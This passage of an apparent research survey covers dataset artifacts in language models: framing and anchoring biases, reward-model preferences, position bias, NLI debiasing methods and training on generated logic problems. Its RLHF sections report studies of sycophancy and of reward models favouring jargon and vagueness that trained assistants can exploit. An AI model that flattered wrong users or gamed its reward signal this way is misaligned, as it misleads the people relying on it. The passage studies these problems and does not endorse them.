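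Simple imitation of human judgement can't explain a reversed framing bias. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the bias, but did not test this. The study used only five questions per bias, so the reversal may not hold for framing in general. Anchoring isn't always a mistake, since a model could reasonably treat "more than 74%" in a question as a hint about what the user has in mind.

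Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in Kraishan's tests, but the amount of reasoning was modest. Claude used an average of 620 tokens when it was allowed 8,192. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations, so the benefit may depend on the task.

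### Artifacts in human ratings

Most assistants go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. The raters' choices are labels, like "entailment" and "contradiction" in SNLI. If the chosen answers tend to be longer or more flattering, the reward model can learn to use length or flattery as a shortcut.

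Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", then rewrote the result to remove the feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

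Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided which one counted as better. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of ratings, then scored the same pairs. On average, their scores contradicted the majority's choice in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above half for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more than people did. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists.

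Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data to find out whether it could explain this. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People favoured jargon less in the controlled pairs than the original raters had. Good answers may contain more technical terms, in which case jargon was a sign of quality in the training data but not the reason for the raters' choices.

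A slight skew like this can turn into a strong preference because of how reward models work. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a reward model has learned only that raters choose answers with jargon 54.4% of the time. It will score those answers higher by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. This difference is small, but when two answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon will score higher every time. The experiment counted any difference in score as a preference, so it somewhat exaggerates the strength of the reward models' bias toward jargon. However, an assistant trained to maximize its score can exploit small differences too.

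Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. This shows that the models' preferences respond to training data, but it doesn't prove that they came from the original ratings.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. A common explanation is that human raters like it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three collections of ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong disagreement with the user to explicit approval. The table compares the grades of the preferred and rejected answers.

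| Ratings | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The raters favored agreement only slightly, and the user was often right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Raters therefore don't generally reward flattery, and much depends on who they are and what they are judging.

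Even a weak preference can matter, because RLHF can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically. In the standard form of RLHF, training ideally changes the odds of an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / β)

When one answer in HH-RLHF was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 58.8% of the time. A reward model that had learned only this preference would score the more agreeable answer about 0.35 higher. The effect on the assistant depends on β, which sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.2, an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree about 85% of the time after training. This value of β is made up, and a real reward model would also respond to whether the answer is correct.

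Length bias behaves similarly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers. It argues that reward models rely on several features, so penalizing length can lead training to favour others instead, most likely agreement and expressed confidence.

Sycophancy has causes other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. They also trained a small model on rewards from a language-model judge. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played them down.

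### The network's design and the order of information

Architecture is the best-supported explanation for some effects of order. With causal masking, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which gives the beginning of a text an advantage. Suppose each layer of a network simply averages all the tokens available at each position. After one layer, the third position contains equal parts of the first three tokens. But the first position still contains only the first token, and the second contains half of each of the first two. If the next layer averages these three positions, the shares in the third position are

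- first token: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 61%
- second token: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 28%
- third token: (1/3) / 3 ≈ 11%

Real models also have residual connections, which carry the information at each position past a layer unchanged. If half of each layer's output comes through these connections, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this U-shaped pattern for networks of any depth and finds it in GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks with random parameters. Training data can't have caused the pattern in these networks, because they were untrained. Its general shape remained in a fully pretrained Qwen2 model. However, the paper measures how strongly each position influences the output, not how accurately a model uses the information there.

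Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in small networks in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Each network read eight labeled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a ninth item. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, but the networks still did better when it came early, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

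Data also mattered in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, where accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training data had favoured the first and last positions. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) likewise attributes this pattern mainly to training tasks, some of which require a model to recall early information and others recent information. Architecture alone can favour early positions, but the data can strengthen or change the effect.

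Position could explain why a model changes its answer when the same options appear in a different order, but it can't explain the anchoring scores, because the number 74 appears only in the treatment prompt.

### Learning facts in one direction

The reversal curse is the clearest evidence that the training objective can also cause failures. A model that has learned the sentence "Ana Ruiz is the mayor of Lindon" may be unable to answer "Who is the mayor of Lindon?" According to Song and colleagues, earlier research found this failure in GPT-type models but not in BERT. Next-word prediction teaches a model to continue "Ana Ruiz is" with "the mayor of Lindon", but not to produce the name when given the office. BERT instead learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides.

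The training sentence is true and contains no bad reasoning, so the model can't have learned the error by imitating it. The comparison with BERT doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because BERT's architecture also allows it to read in both directions. Researchers have tried to correct the error by adding reversed sentences to the training text, so better data can be a sensible remedy even when the data didn't cause the error.

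Song and colleagues also describe research that points to next-word prediction as the cause of a broader weakness, in which models stick to familiar patterns when the situation requires something else. This explanation is harder to test because doing so requires training the same network on the same text with a different objective. Kassner and Schütze came close to such a test in an experiment with an artificial language, which suggested that the objective partly caused BERT's trouble with negation.

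## Can artifacts be removed from the data or from the training?

If a model learns a shortcut from skewed training data, developers can try to remove the skew, or they can change the training so that it no longer rewards the shortcut. Most tests of both approaches use NLI, because its artifacts are well documented.

### Filtering out easy examples

The simplest remedy is to delete the examples that contain a clue, but this can create a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every SNLI contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes useful examples, such as those where "animal" is a clue to entailment but also helps teach a model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels.

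*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a filter that needs no list of known clues. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random tenth of the examples, set those aside, and used the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the data, and had each one predict the labels of the rest.
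3. They gave each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. They deleted the most predictable examples and returned to step 2, stopping when few examples scored above a threshold.

The strictest version of the filter left 92,000 of the 550,000 examples. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% on the filtered one. The dataset's smaller size explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3% with 92,000 randomly chosen examples. RoBERTa given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter weakened the clues in the hypotheses but did not remove them all.

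Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The predictability score can't distinguish examples that contain a clue from those that are simply easy, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete both kinds.

A milder version of the filter, which kept 182,000 examples, was used to test whether filtering makes a better training set. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rules give the wrong answer.

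| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 random examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 filtered examples | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

This is a clear improvement with a third of the data, though the constituent score varied a lot between training runs. The benefit was much smaller in seven other categories of difficult NLI examples, where filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on all of SNLI.

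A filter can also remove only the clues that its model can use. HellaSwag was built with an earlier method, adversarial filtering, which generates surplus wrong answers and keeps those that fool a current model. According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, the first models tested on HellaSwag scored 47%, but later ones soon reached 93%. Some of that progress may be real. However, LLaMA-2 later did well without seeing the questions, so the filter had left clues that a stronger model could find.

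### Collecting examples that fool a model

Researchers can pay people to write new examples that a current model gets wrong, instead of filtering old ones. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label. A model then classified the hypothesis, and the worker saw its answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, other people checked whether the worker's label was correct. A worker who relied on "not" to write contradictions would fail if the model had learned the same clue.

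Nie and colleagues collected data in three rounds and trained a stronger model after each. The share of hypotheses that verifiably fooled the model fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages.

To measure the value of this data, they trained RoBERTa on two sets of equal size. One contained only SNLI and MultiNLI examples, and the other replaced some of them with the new ones. The replacement raised accuracy on first-round examples from 45.1% to 72.6%, and on later-round examples from about 27% to 42%. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed.

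On tests by other researchers, the gains depended on the skill tested. In a separate comparison, adding the new data to RoBERTa's training set raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. About a third of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed from the first two rounds involved numbers, which may explain the improvement. Accuracy hardly changed on tests with misleading negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or misleading word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although these are the best-known shortcuts in NLI.

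The workers also left new clues. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing, so the old clues no longer worked. But one trained on the new data scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. In the last two rounds, a RoBERTa model that was also given the passages did only about two points better than a hypothesis-only model with the same training data. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test, which consists entirely of examples that similar models had gotten wrong. That explains why the full model did badly, but not why the hypothesis-only model beat chance.

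### Small edits that change the label

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of existing examples, edited just enough to make a different label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers do this for about 1,700 SNLI training pairs. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. One original hypothesis was that a woman washes dishes in the river while camping. The premise did not mention camping, so the label was neutral. Deleting "while camping" changed the label to entailment.

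The premise edits target hypothesis-only shortcuts. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, each giving a different label, so a model can't infer the label from the hypothesis alone. The table compares 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs with 8,300 pairs consisting of originals and their edited versions. The hypothesis-only model is a small network, and BERT received both the premise and the hypothesis.

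| Training data | Hypothesis-only, SNLI | BERT, SNLI | BERT, edited premises | BERT, edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 60.2% | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Originals and edits | 44.0% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

The edits weakened the clues. Training on the edited examples made BERT much more accurate on examples with changed premises but lowered its SNLI score by about four points. However, the tests on which BERT improved came from the same workers' edits as the training data.

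Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to film reviews, where workers turned positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. These gains did carry over to other datasets. Training on the resulting data rather than on the same number of ordinary reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

For NLI, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found no such benefit in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the edited dataset and on equally large random samples of SNLI, then tested it on MultiNLI, where the edited data gave no better results. The edited dataset did give better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits were useful as extra data, but ordinary new examples were just as useful. Huang and colleagues also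 assume that a targeted edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, so editing seems no cheaper.

One reason may be that edited copies repeat most of their wording. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. On a test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, training on the edited data gave worse results than training on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, since adding a "no" is also an easy way to edit a hypothesis. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports the idea that the edits were too small. It found that freer, machine-generated rewrites worked better than minimal edits for sentiment classification, provided they stayed fairly similar to the original.

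### How often should an edit change the label?

Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits would remove the correlation between a word and a label. Consider all the edited film reviews that contain a certain word, and suppose that 80% of them were positive before editing. If each edit changes the label with probability s, whatever the label was, the positive share afterwards is

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s

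The share stays at 80% if the edits never change the label, and becomes 20%, which is just as skewed in the other direction, if they always change it. Only s = 1/2 gives 50%, so Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the label about half the time. Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is unrealistic for language, so they offer the result as a guideline.

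Researchers' edits to two datasets fit this prediction. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions correlated significantly with the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

Edits that always change the label can still be useful. Gardner and colleagues looked at the edited texts on their own, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and edits together. If 80% of the original texts containing a word are positive and the edits leave the word in place, then 20% of the edited copies are positive, and 50% of the two sets combined. For this reason, "romantic" and "horror" stopped predicting the rating in the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used. The method can't balance the words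 that editors add or delete, which in NLI include negations.

### Training alongside a biased model

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a bias-only model, which could use nothing but the suspected shortcut. They then trained the main model as part of a team with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling them to add up to 1:

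p(label) ∝ p_bias(label) × p_main(label)

Training adjusts only the main model, which then works alone after training.

Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first label is correct, and the main model is still undecided, with 1/3 for each. The main model alone would have a loss of −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. The two models combined give the correct label a probability of 0.9, so their loss is only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus that label's probability, which is 0.67 for the main model alone but only 0.10 for the combination. The main model therefore learns little from examples that the bias-only model already classifies correctly with high confidence.

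If the second label is correct instead, the combined model gives it a probability of only 0.05, so the loss is about 3.00 and the gradient on that label's score has a size of 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

For HANS, the bias-only model used features such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method reached 69.2% on HANS. It trains the main model alone but weights each example by 1 minus the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Clark and colleagues warn that results on HANS varied a lot between training runs.

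Multiplying the probabilities can also teach the main model a new bias. In one artificial dataset, a marker usually indicated the label, but a second marker showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model in these unreliable cases. When the main model was later used alone, with the first marker now random, it gave the label that marker indicated a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct figure of about 33%. Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example.

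All these versions require researchers to know the shortcut in advance, and the results improve the more they know about the test. Another test adds a misleading sentence, worded much like the question, to a passage. The bias-only model chose the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The main model's score rose from 42.5 to 48.3, and to 51.8 when the bias-only model ignored numbers and pronouns, which the misleading sentences never shared with the question. Clark and colleagues also tuned this version on the test set because they had no other suitable data. The main model's score on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9 in the better case.

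Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), citing earlier research, note in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that suppressing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely more on others. Penalising long answers can have a similar effect when developers train assistants.

### Is complete balance possible or desirable?

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a model could learn anything from a dataset free of clues. They also argue that complete balance is undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. The answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, and on whether the conversation is about the television series *The West Wing*. A model should still have a default answer when nobody mentions either. It should also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, even though some gifts are disappointing. A model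 would not learn this from a dataset in which happy and unhappy recipients were equally common.

They accept that partial balancing can help models generalise, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default assumption can do harm. In other cases, they would rather add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of words such as "great".

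Gardner and colleagues had already answered part of this argument by distinguishing two goals. A company that wants to sort film reviews should use the fact that "amazing" usually signals approval, but a researcher testing whether a model understands how words combine has to remove that clue. On this view, balance matters most in tests. The argument about defaults is also weaker for models that learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining, because balancing a small fine-tuning dataset does not necessarily erase that knowledge.

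Whether balancing works also depends on the feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues that balancing is better suited to features that should not affect the answer, such as a director's name in a film review, than to words such as "not", which a model needs to find the answer. Balancing does not make a model equally accurate with and without such a word, and removing information about the word from the model's internal representations makes the model much worse at the task. Shaikh and colleagues' perfect score with balanced syllogisms fits this distinction, because the plausibility of a conclusion is irrelevant to validity.

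### Choosing training data for large models

Companies that sell access to their models usually let customers fine-tune them on their own examples but not change the training method, so these customers cannot use Clark and colleagues' method. Stacey and colleagues studied this situation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two small commercial models that newer ones have since replaced.

They first fine-tuned both on 10,000 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy on SNLI and average accuracy on two groups of other NLI tests.

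| Model | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning made both models better at SNLI and worse at the harder tests. The comparison somewhat exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's loss, because Stacey and colleagues defined a test as hard if this model scored below 70% on it after fine-tuning. But Gemini's loss was larger, and its scores weren't used to select the tests. The results support another of Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestions, that developers should stop fine-tuning on large datasets when a model can already do the task from a few examples.

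Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's training examples, keeping the total at 10,000. Adding examples that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, much as in adversarial collection, did not improve average accuracy on the harder tests, which was 59.4% compared with 59.6% before. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points on one test of cause and effect but fell by 4.5 points on a test of implied meanings. Some of the added examples may have been mislabelled, since a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a mistake.

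Other replacements worked better. Choosing more complex SNLI examples improved results on the harder tests, and adding examples written by the model itself improved results on the easier ones. Asking the model for longer and more complicated examples improved results on both. The researchers did not use the outside tests to tune these methods, so the gains are better evidence of general improvement than those of Clark and colleagues. However, all the tests were NLI, and a method would have to add more than five points on the harder ones just to recover what GPT-4o-mini had lost through fine-tuning.

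The choice of model made a larger difference. DeBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, averaged 48.4% on the harder tests after training on all of SNLI, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.6% after training on less than 2% of it, with no attempt to remove artifacts.

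## Can a model learn to reason from generated logical arguments?

Developers can have a computer program write new examples instead of cleaning up ones that people wrote. A program that applies the rules of logic commits no fallacies, has no annotator's habits and can produce as many arguments as a model needs. Betz and colleagues tried this approach in 2020. They likened it to a critical thinking course, in which students learn mainly by working through many good examples.

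### Building the arguments

Betz and colleagues started from eight simple valid forms of argument, which they call base schemes. They marked three of these as core schemes because they are especially simple and common:

- Generalised modus ponens: every F is a G, and Ann is an F, so Ann is a G.
- Generalised contraposition: every F is a G, so whoever is not a G is not an F.
- Hypothetical syllogism, or the chain rule: every F is a G, and every G is an H, so every F is an H.

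The other five include modus tollens (every F is a G, and Ann is not a G, so Ann is not an F) and disjunctive syllogism, which rules out one of two possibilities. The researchers then varied the base schemes by hand, adding negations, replacing single properties with combinations such as "F or H", and applying De Morgan's laws, by which "not both F and G" means the same as "not F or not G". This produced 71 schemes in all.

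A program turned each scheme into English in five steps, which one of the paper's examples illustrates:

1. It chose a scheme, here a negated version of the chain rule: every F is a G, and every G is not an H, so every F is not an H.
2. It chose an English pattern for each statement. "Every F is a G" could stay as it is or become "Being a G is necessary for being an F".
3. It filled in the letters from one subject area. F became "workmate of Brad", G became "classmate of James" and H became "classmate of Theodore".
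4. It put the premises in random order.
5. It added an introduction about who is related to whom, labelled the premises and put "So, necessarily" before the conclusion.

Other arguments were about football fans, shampoo buyers or the ingredients of soap. For testing, the researchers set aside some of the sentence patterns and two subject areas, dinosaurs and philosophers.

### What GPT-2 learned

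Betz and colleagues further trained three sizes of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, to predict the next word, as in pretraining. One training set contained only the core schemes, another all eight base schemes and a third all 71. The largest sets had 36,000 arguments, mixed with an equal number of extracts from news stories and books.

The researchers tested the models by cutting off the end of an argument and having them complete it. In the split task, the conclusion about Brad's workmates stops after "not a", and the model has to supply "classmate of Theodore". In the extended task, it stops earlier, so the model has to supply "not a classmate of Theodore". The inverted score is how often the model gives the opposite, "a classmate of Theodore", so a lower score is better.

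The table shows results for the largest model. Training on the core or base schemes left out many of the 71 schemes, and the middle columns show results for those.

| Task | Before training | Unseen schemes | Unseen schemes, new subjects and wording | Schemes in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 21.4% | 85.4% | 69.4% | 99.9% |
| Extended | 10.7% | 60.3% | 45.8% | 99.9% |
| Inverted (wrong) | 1.5% | 16.9% | 22.1% | 0.0% |

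Some of what the model learned clearly carried over to new kinds of argument, but it learned less about negation than about which property to name. Before training, it seldom named the right property, but when it did, it got the negation right 88% of the time (10.7 out of 12.2). After training, this share was 78% on unseen schemes, and 67% with new subjects and wording. Even after training on all eight base schemes, the model gave more wrong than right completions for the negated versions of modus ponens.

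The split task also has a shortcut. In all three core schemes, the missing property is the one that has appeared only once so far. In the chain rule, for example, F and G have each appeared twice when the conclusion breaks off, and H once. A model could learn to copy the property that has appeared once, which would also give the right answer for modus tollens, a scheme it had not seen. The extended task is a better test because a model cannot determine by counting properties whether to negate the last one.

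Betz and colleagues also wrote an argument by hand that did not resemble the training text: "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes..." The largest model, trained only on the core schemes, answered "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts. Before this training, it had done so only twice, and had more often written that Hermes "is immortal" or even "is mortal". The smallest model, trained on the same arguments, succeeded only twice. It tended to change the subject, in one case concluding that Hermes is not an infrequent user of a certain shampoo. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model needs good general language skills before it can apply an argument pattern to new material.

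### Did the training help with other tasks?

The researchers then gave the models four existing tests without training on them. The clearest gain came on the diagnostic part of GLUE, a collection of language tests, which consists of curated NLI sentence pairs. Accuracy rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on model size, although Betz and colleagues report up to 15 in the abstracts of both this paper and the version published in 2021. Training on the core schemes alone was enough to produce this gain.

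On SNLI, the small and medium models improved by up to 8 points, but the largest got worse. Betz and colleagues suggest that it had already learned the relevant skills in pretraining, or that its score before the additional training was high by luck. The training made no difference on LogiQA, a set of questions from the Chinese civil service examination, or on the task of choosing an argument's unstated assumption, where Niven and Kao had found clues in the wording.

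A gain on SNLI would be hard to interpret even if it were consistent. GPT-2 had not trained on SNLI's labels, so it could not have learned that "sleeping" signals a contradiction there. But it could have learned to rely on word overlap, because the conclusions of the generated arguments consist almost entirely of words from the premises. The researchers classified each pair of sentences by whether the model gave the second sentence the highest probability after "Therefore", after "This rules out that" or after "This neither entails nor rules out that". If training had made repeated words more probable after "Therefore", the model would label more pairs with high word overlap as entailment. Those labels would often be correct in SNLI, whether or not the model had compared the sentences' meanings. The HANS pairs on which word overlap is misleading would have been a useful control.

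The training also made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Their perplexity on it, a measure of prediction error, rose by a factor of 1.5, even though half of the training extracts were ordinary prose. Betz and colleagues recommend using a larger share of ordinary text.

### RuleTaker

A few months earlier, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) had reported much higher scores on generated logic problems. Its RuleTaker models receive a short list of facts and rules and have to decide whether a statement follows from them. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. Any statement that does not follow counts as false.

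The main model, a version of RoBERTa, answered 99% of new problems correctly. After training on problems with up to three steps, it also solved 97.6% of those with five. When trained on only one or two steps, it solved 12.3% and 37.2% of five-step problems, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Most statements in the longer problems were true, and Clark and colleagues noticed that a model trained without any inference steps had learned to call every statement false unless the text stated it outright.

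They also removed single sentences from the problems. When a proof depended on the missing sentence, the model correctly changed its answer from true to false 81% of the time. Removing an irrelevant sentence almost never changed its answer. The model did well on hand-written problems about birds and most of those about electrical circuits, but it answered only 66.6% correctly when crowd workers had reworded the rules. Adding reworded examples to the training data raised this to 98.8%.

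The circuit problems revealed a weakness in the generated data. On the most complicated set, the model with the most varied training scored 76.7%, while one trained on a single step scored 97.5%. The models with deeper training made nearly all their errors on a kind of question that the generating program had hardly ever produced. Clark and colleagues leave open whether the models were really reasoning.

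### The paradox of learning to reason

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious objection to training on generated logic. They used even simpler problems, with no negation and only one sentence pattern for each kind of statement. Each problem lists facts about Alice, such as that she is happy, and rules with one to three conditions. The model decides whether another adjective must apply to her, which takes up to six steps of reasoning.

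The researchers first proved that BERT can solve these problems. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer applies the rules once, adding any new conclusions to the list of facts. This version made no mistakes on problems of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT failed, its architecture would not be the reason.

They then generated training problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out which adjectives followed. In the label-first method, they decided at random which adjectives would be true, then chose facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but each produces some kinds more often than others. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

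| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them should do equally well on both. Training on a mixture did not solve the problem. After this training, BERT scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the label-first method.

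### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang and colleagues explain the paradox by showing that even flawless logic problems contain statistical clues to the answer. The simplest clue is the number of rules. Suppose there are ten adjectives, one of them is known to apply to Alice, and each rule leads from one adjective to another, which makes 90 possible rules. A single random rule has a 1 in 90 chance of leading from the known adjective to the one in the question, while all 90 rules together prove that every adjective applies to Alice. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be true more often when there are more rules.

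In the rule-first data, 49.9% of the statements were true in problems with 38 rules, and 92.7% were true in problems with 80 rules. This is a dataset bias but not an annotation artifact, because nobody's writing habits or mistakes caused it. Having a program generate the data instead of people writing it does not remove this bias.

To test whether BERT used this clue, the researchers selected problems so that true and false answers were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. BERT trained on the original rule-first data scored 95.5% on the original six-step problems but 88.3% on the balanced ones, which shows that it had used the clue. Training on the balanced data raised its accuracy on six-step label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing the clue solved only a small part of the problem.

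Removing all such clues would be extremely expensive. If a share p of the problems with certain features are true, a balanced set can keep all the false ones but only as many true ones. The program therefore has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as it keeps. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were true, so it has to generate more than five times as many. Among those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% were true, and the factor is about 56. There are countless other combinations, many of which nobody would think to check.

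Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". This seems too strong for the model trained on rule-first problems, which still got 96.0% of the three-step label-first problems right. It may have learned a method that works for short proofs and used statistical clues for longer ones. BERT also had to answer without writing down any intermediate conclusions.

### Proofs one step at a time

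In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) tested whether writing out proofs solves the problem. They repeated the BERT experiment and then trained two versions of BART, a text-generating model of similar size. The first version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. The second chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applied each rule and added the conclusion to the facts before the model chose the next.

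| Method | Trained rule-first, tested label-first | Trained label-first, tested rule-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (BERT) | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Whole proof (BART) | 75.2% | 80.6% |
| One step at a time (BART and program) | 99.99% | 99.87% |

Writing whole proofs did not reliably help. After training on label-first problems, the model that wrote whole proofs had apparently learned a new shortcut. It answered "false" too often on problems with long proofs because false statements were more common among them. Choosing one step at a time almost eliminated the difference in performance between the two kinds of problem. The number of rules is a good predictor of whether a statement is true but a very poor predictor of which rule to apply next, so training no longer rewards using it as a shortcut.

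This is the most direct answer to the objection, but the program, not the model, kept track of the facts and rejected rules whose conditions were not met. The model rarely suggested such rules, and its remaining mistakes were often in wording, such as writing "courageous" where the rule said "fearless".

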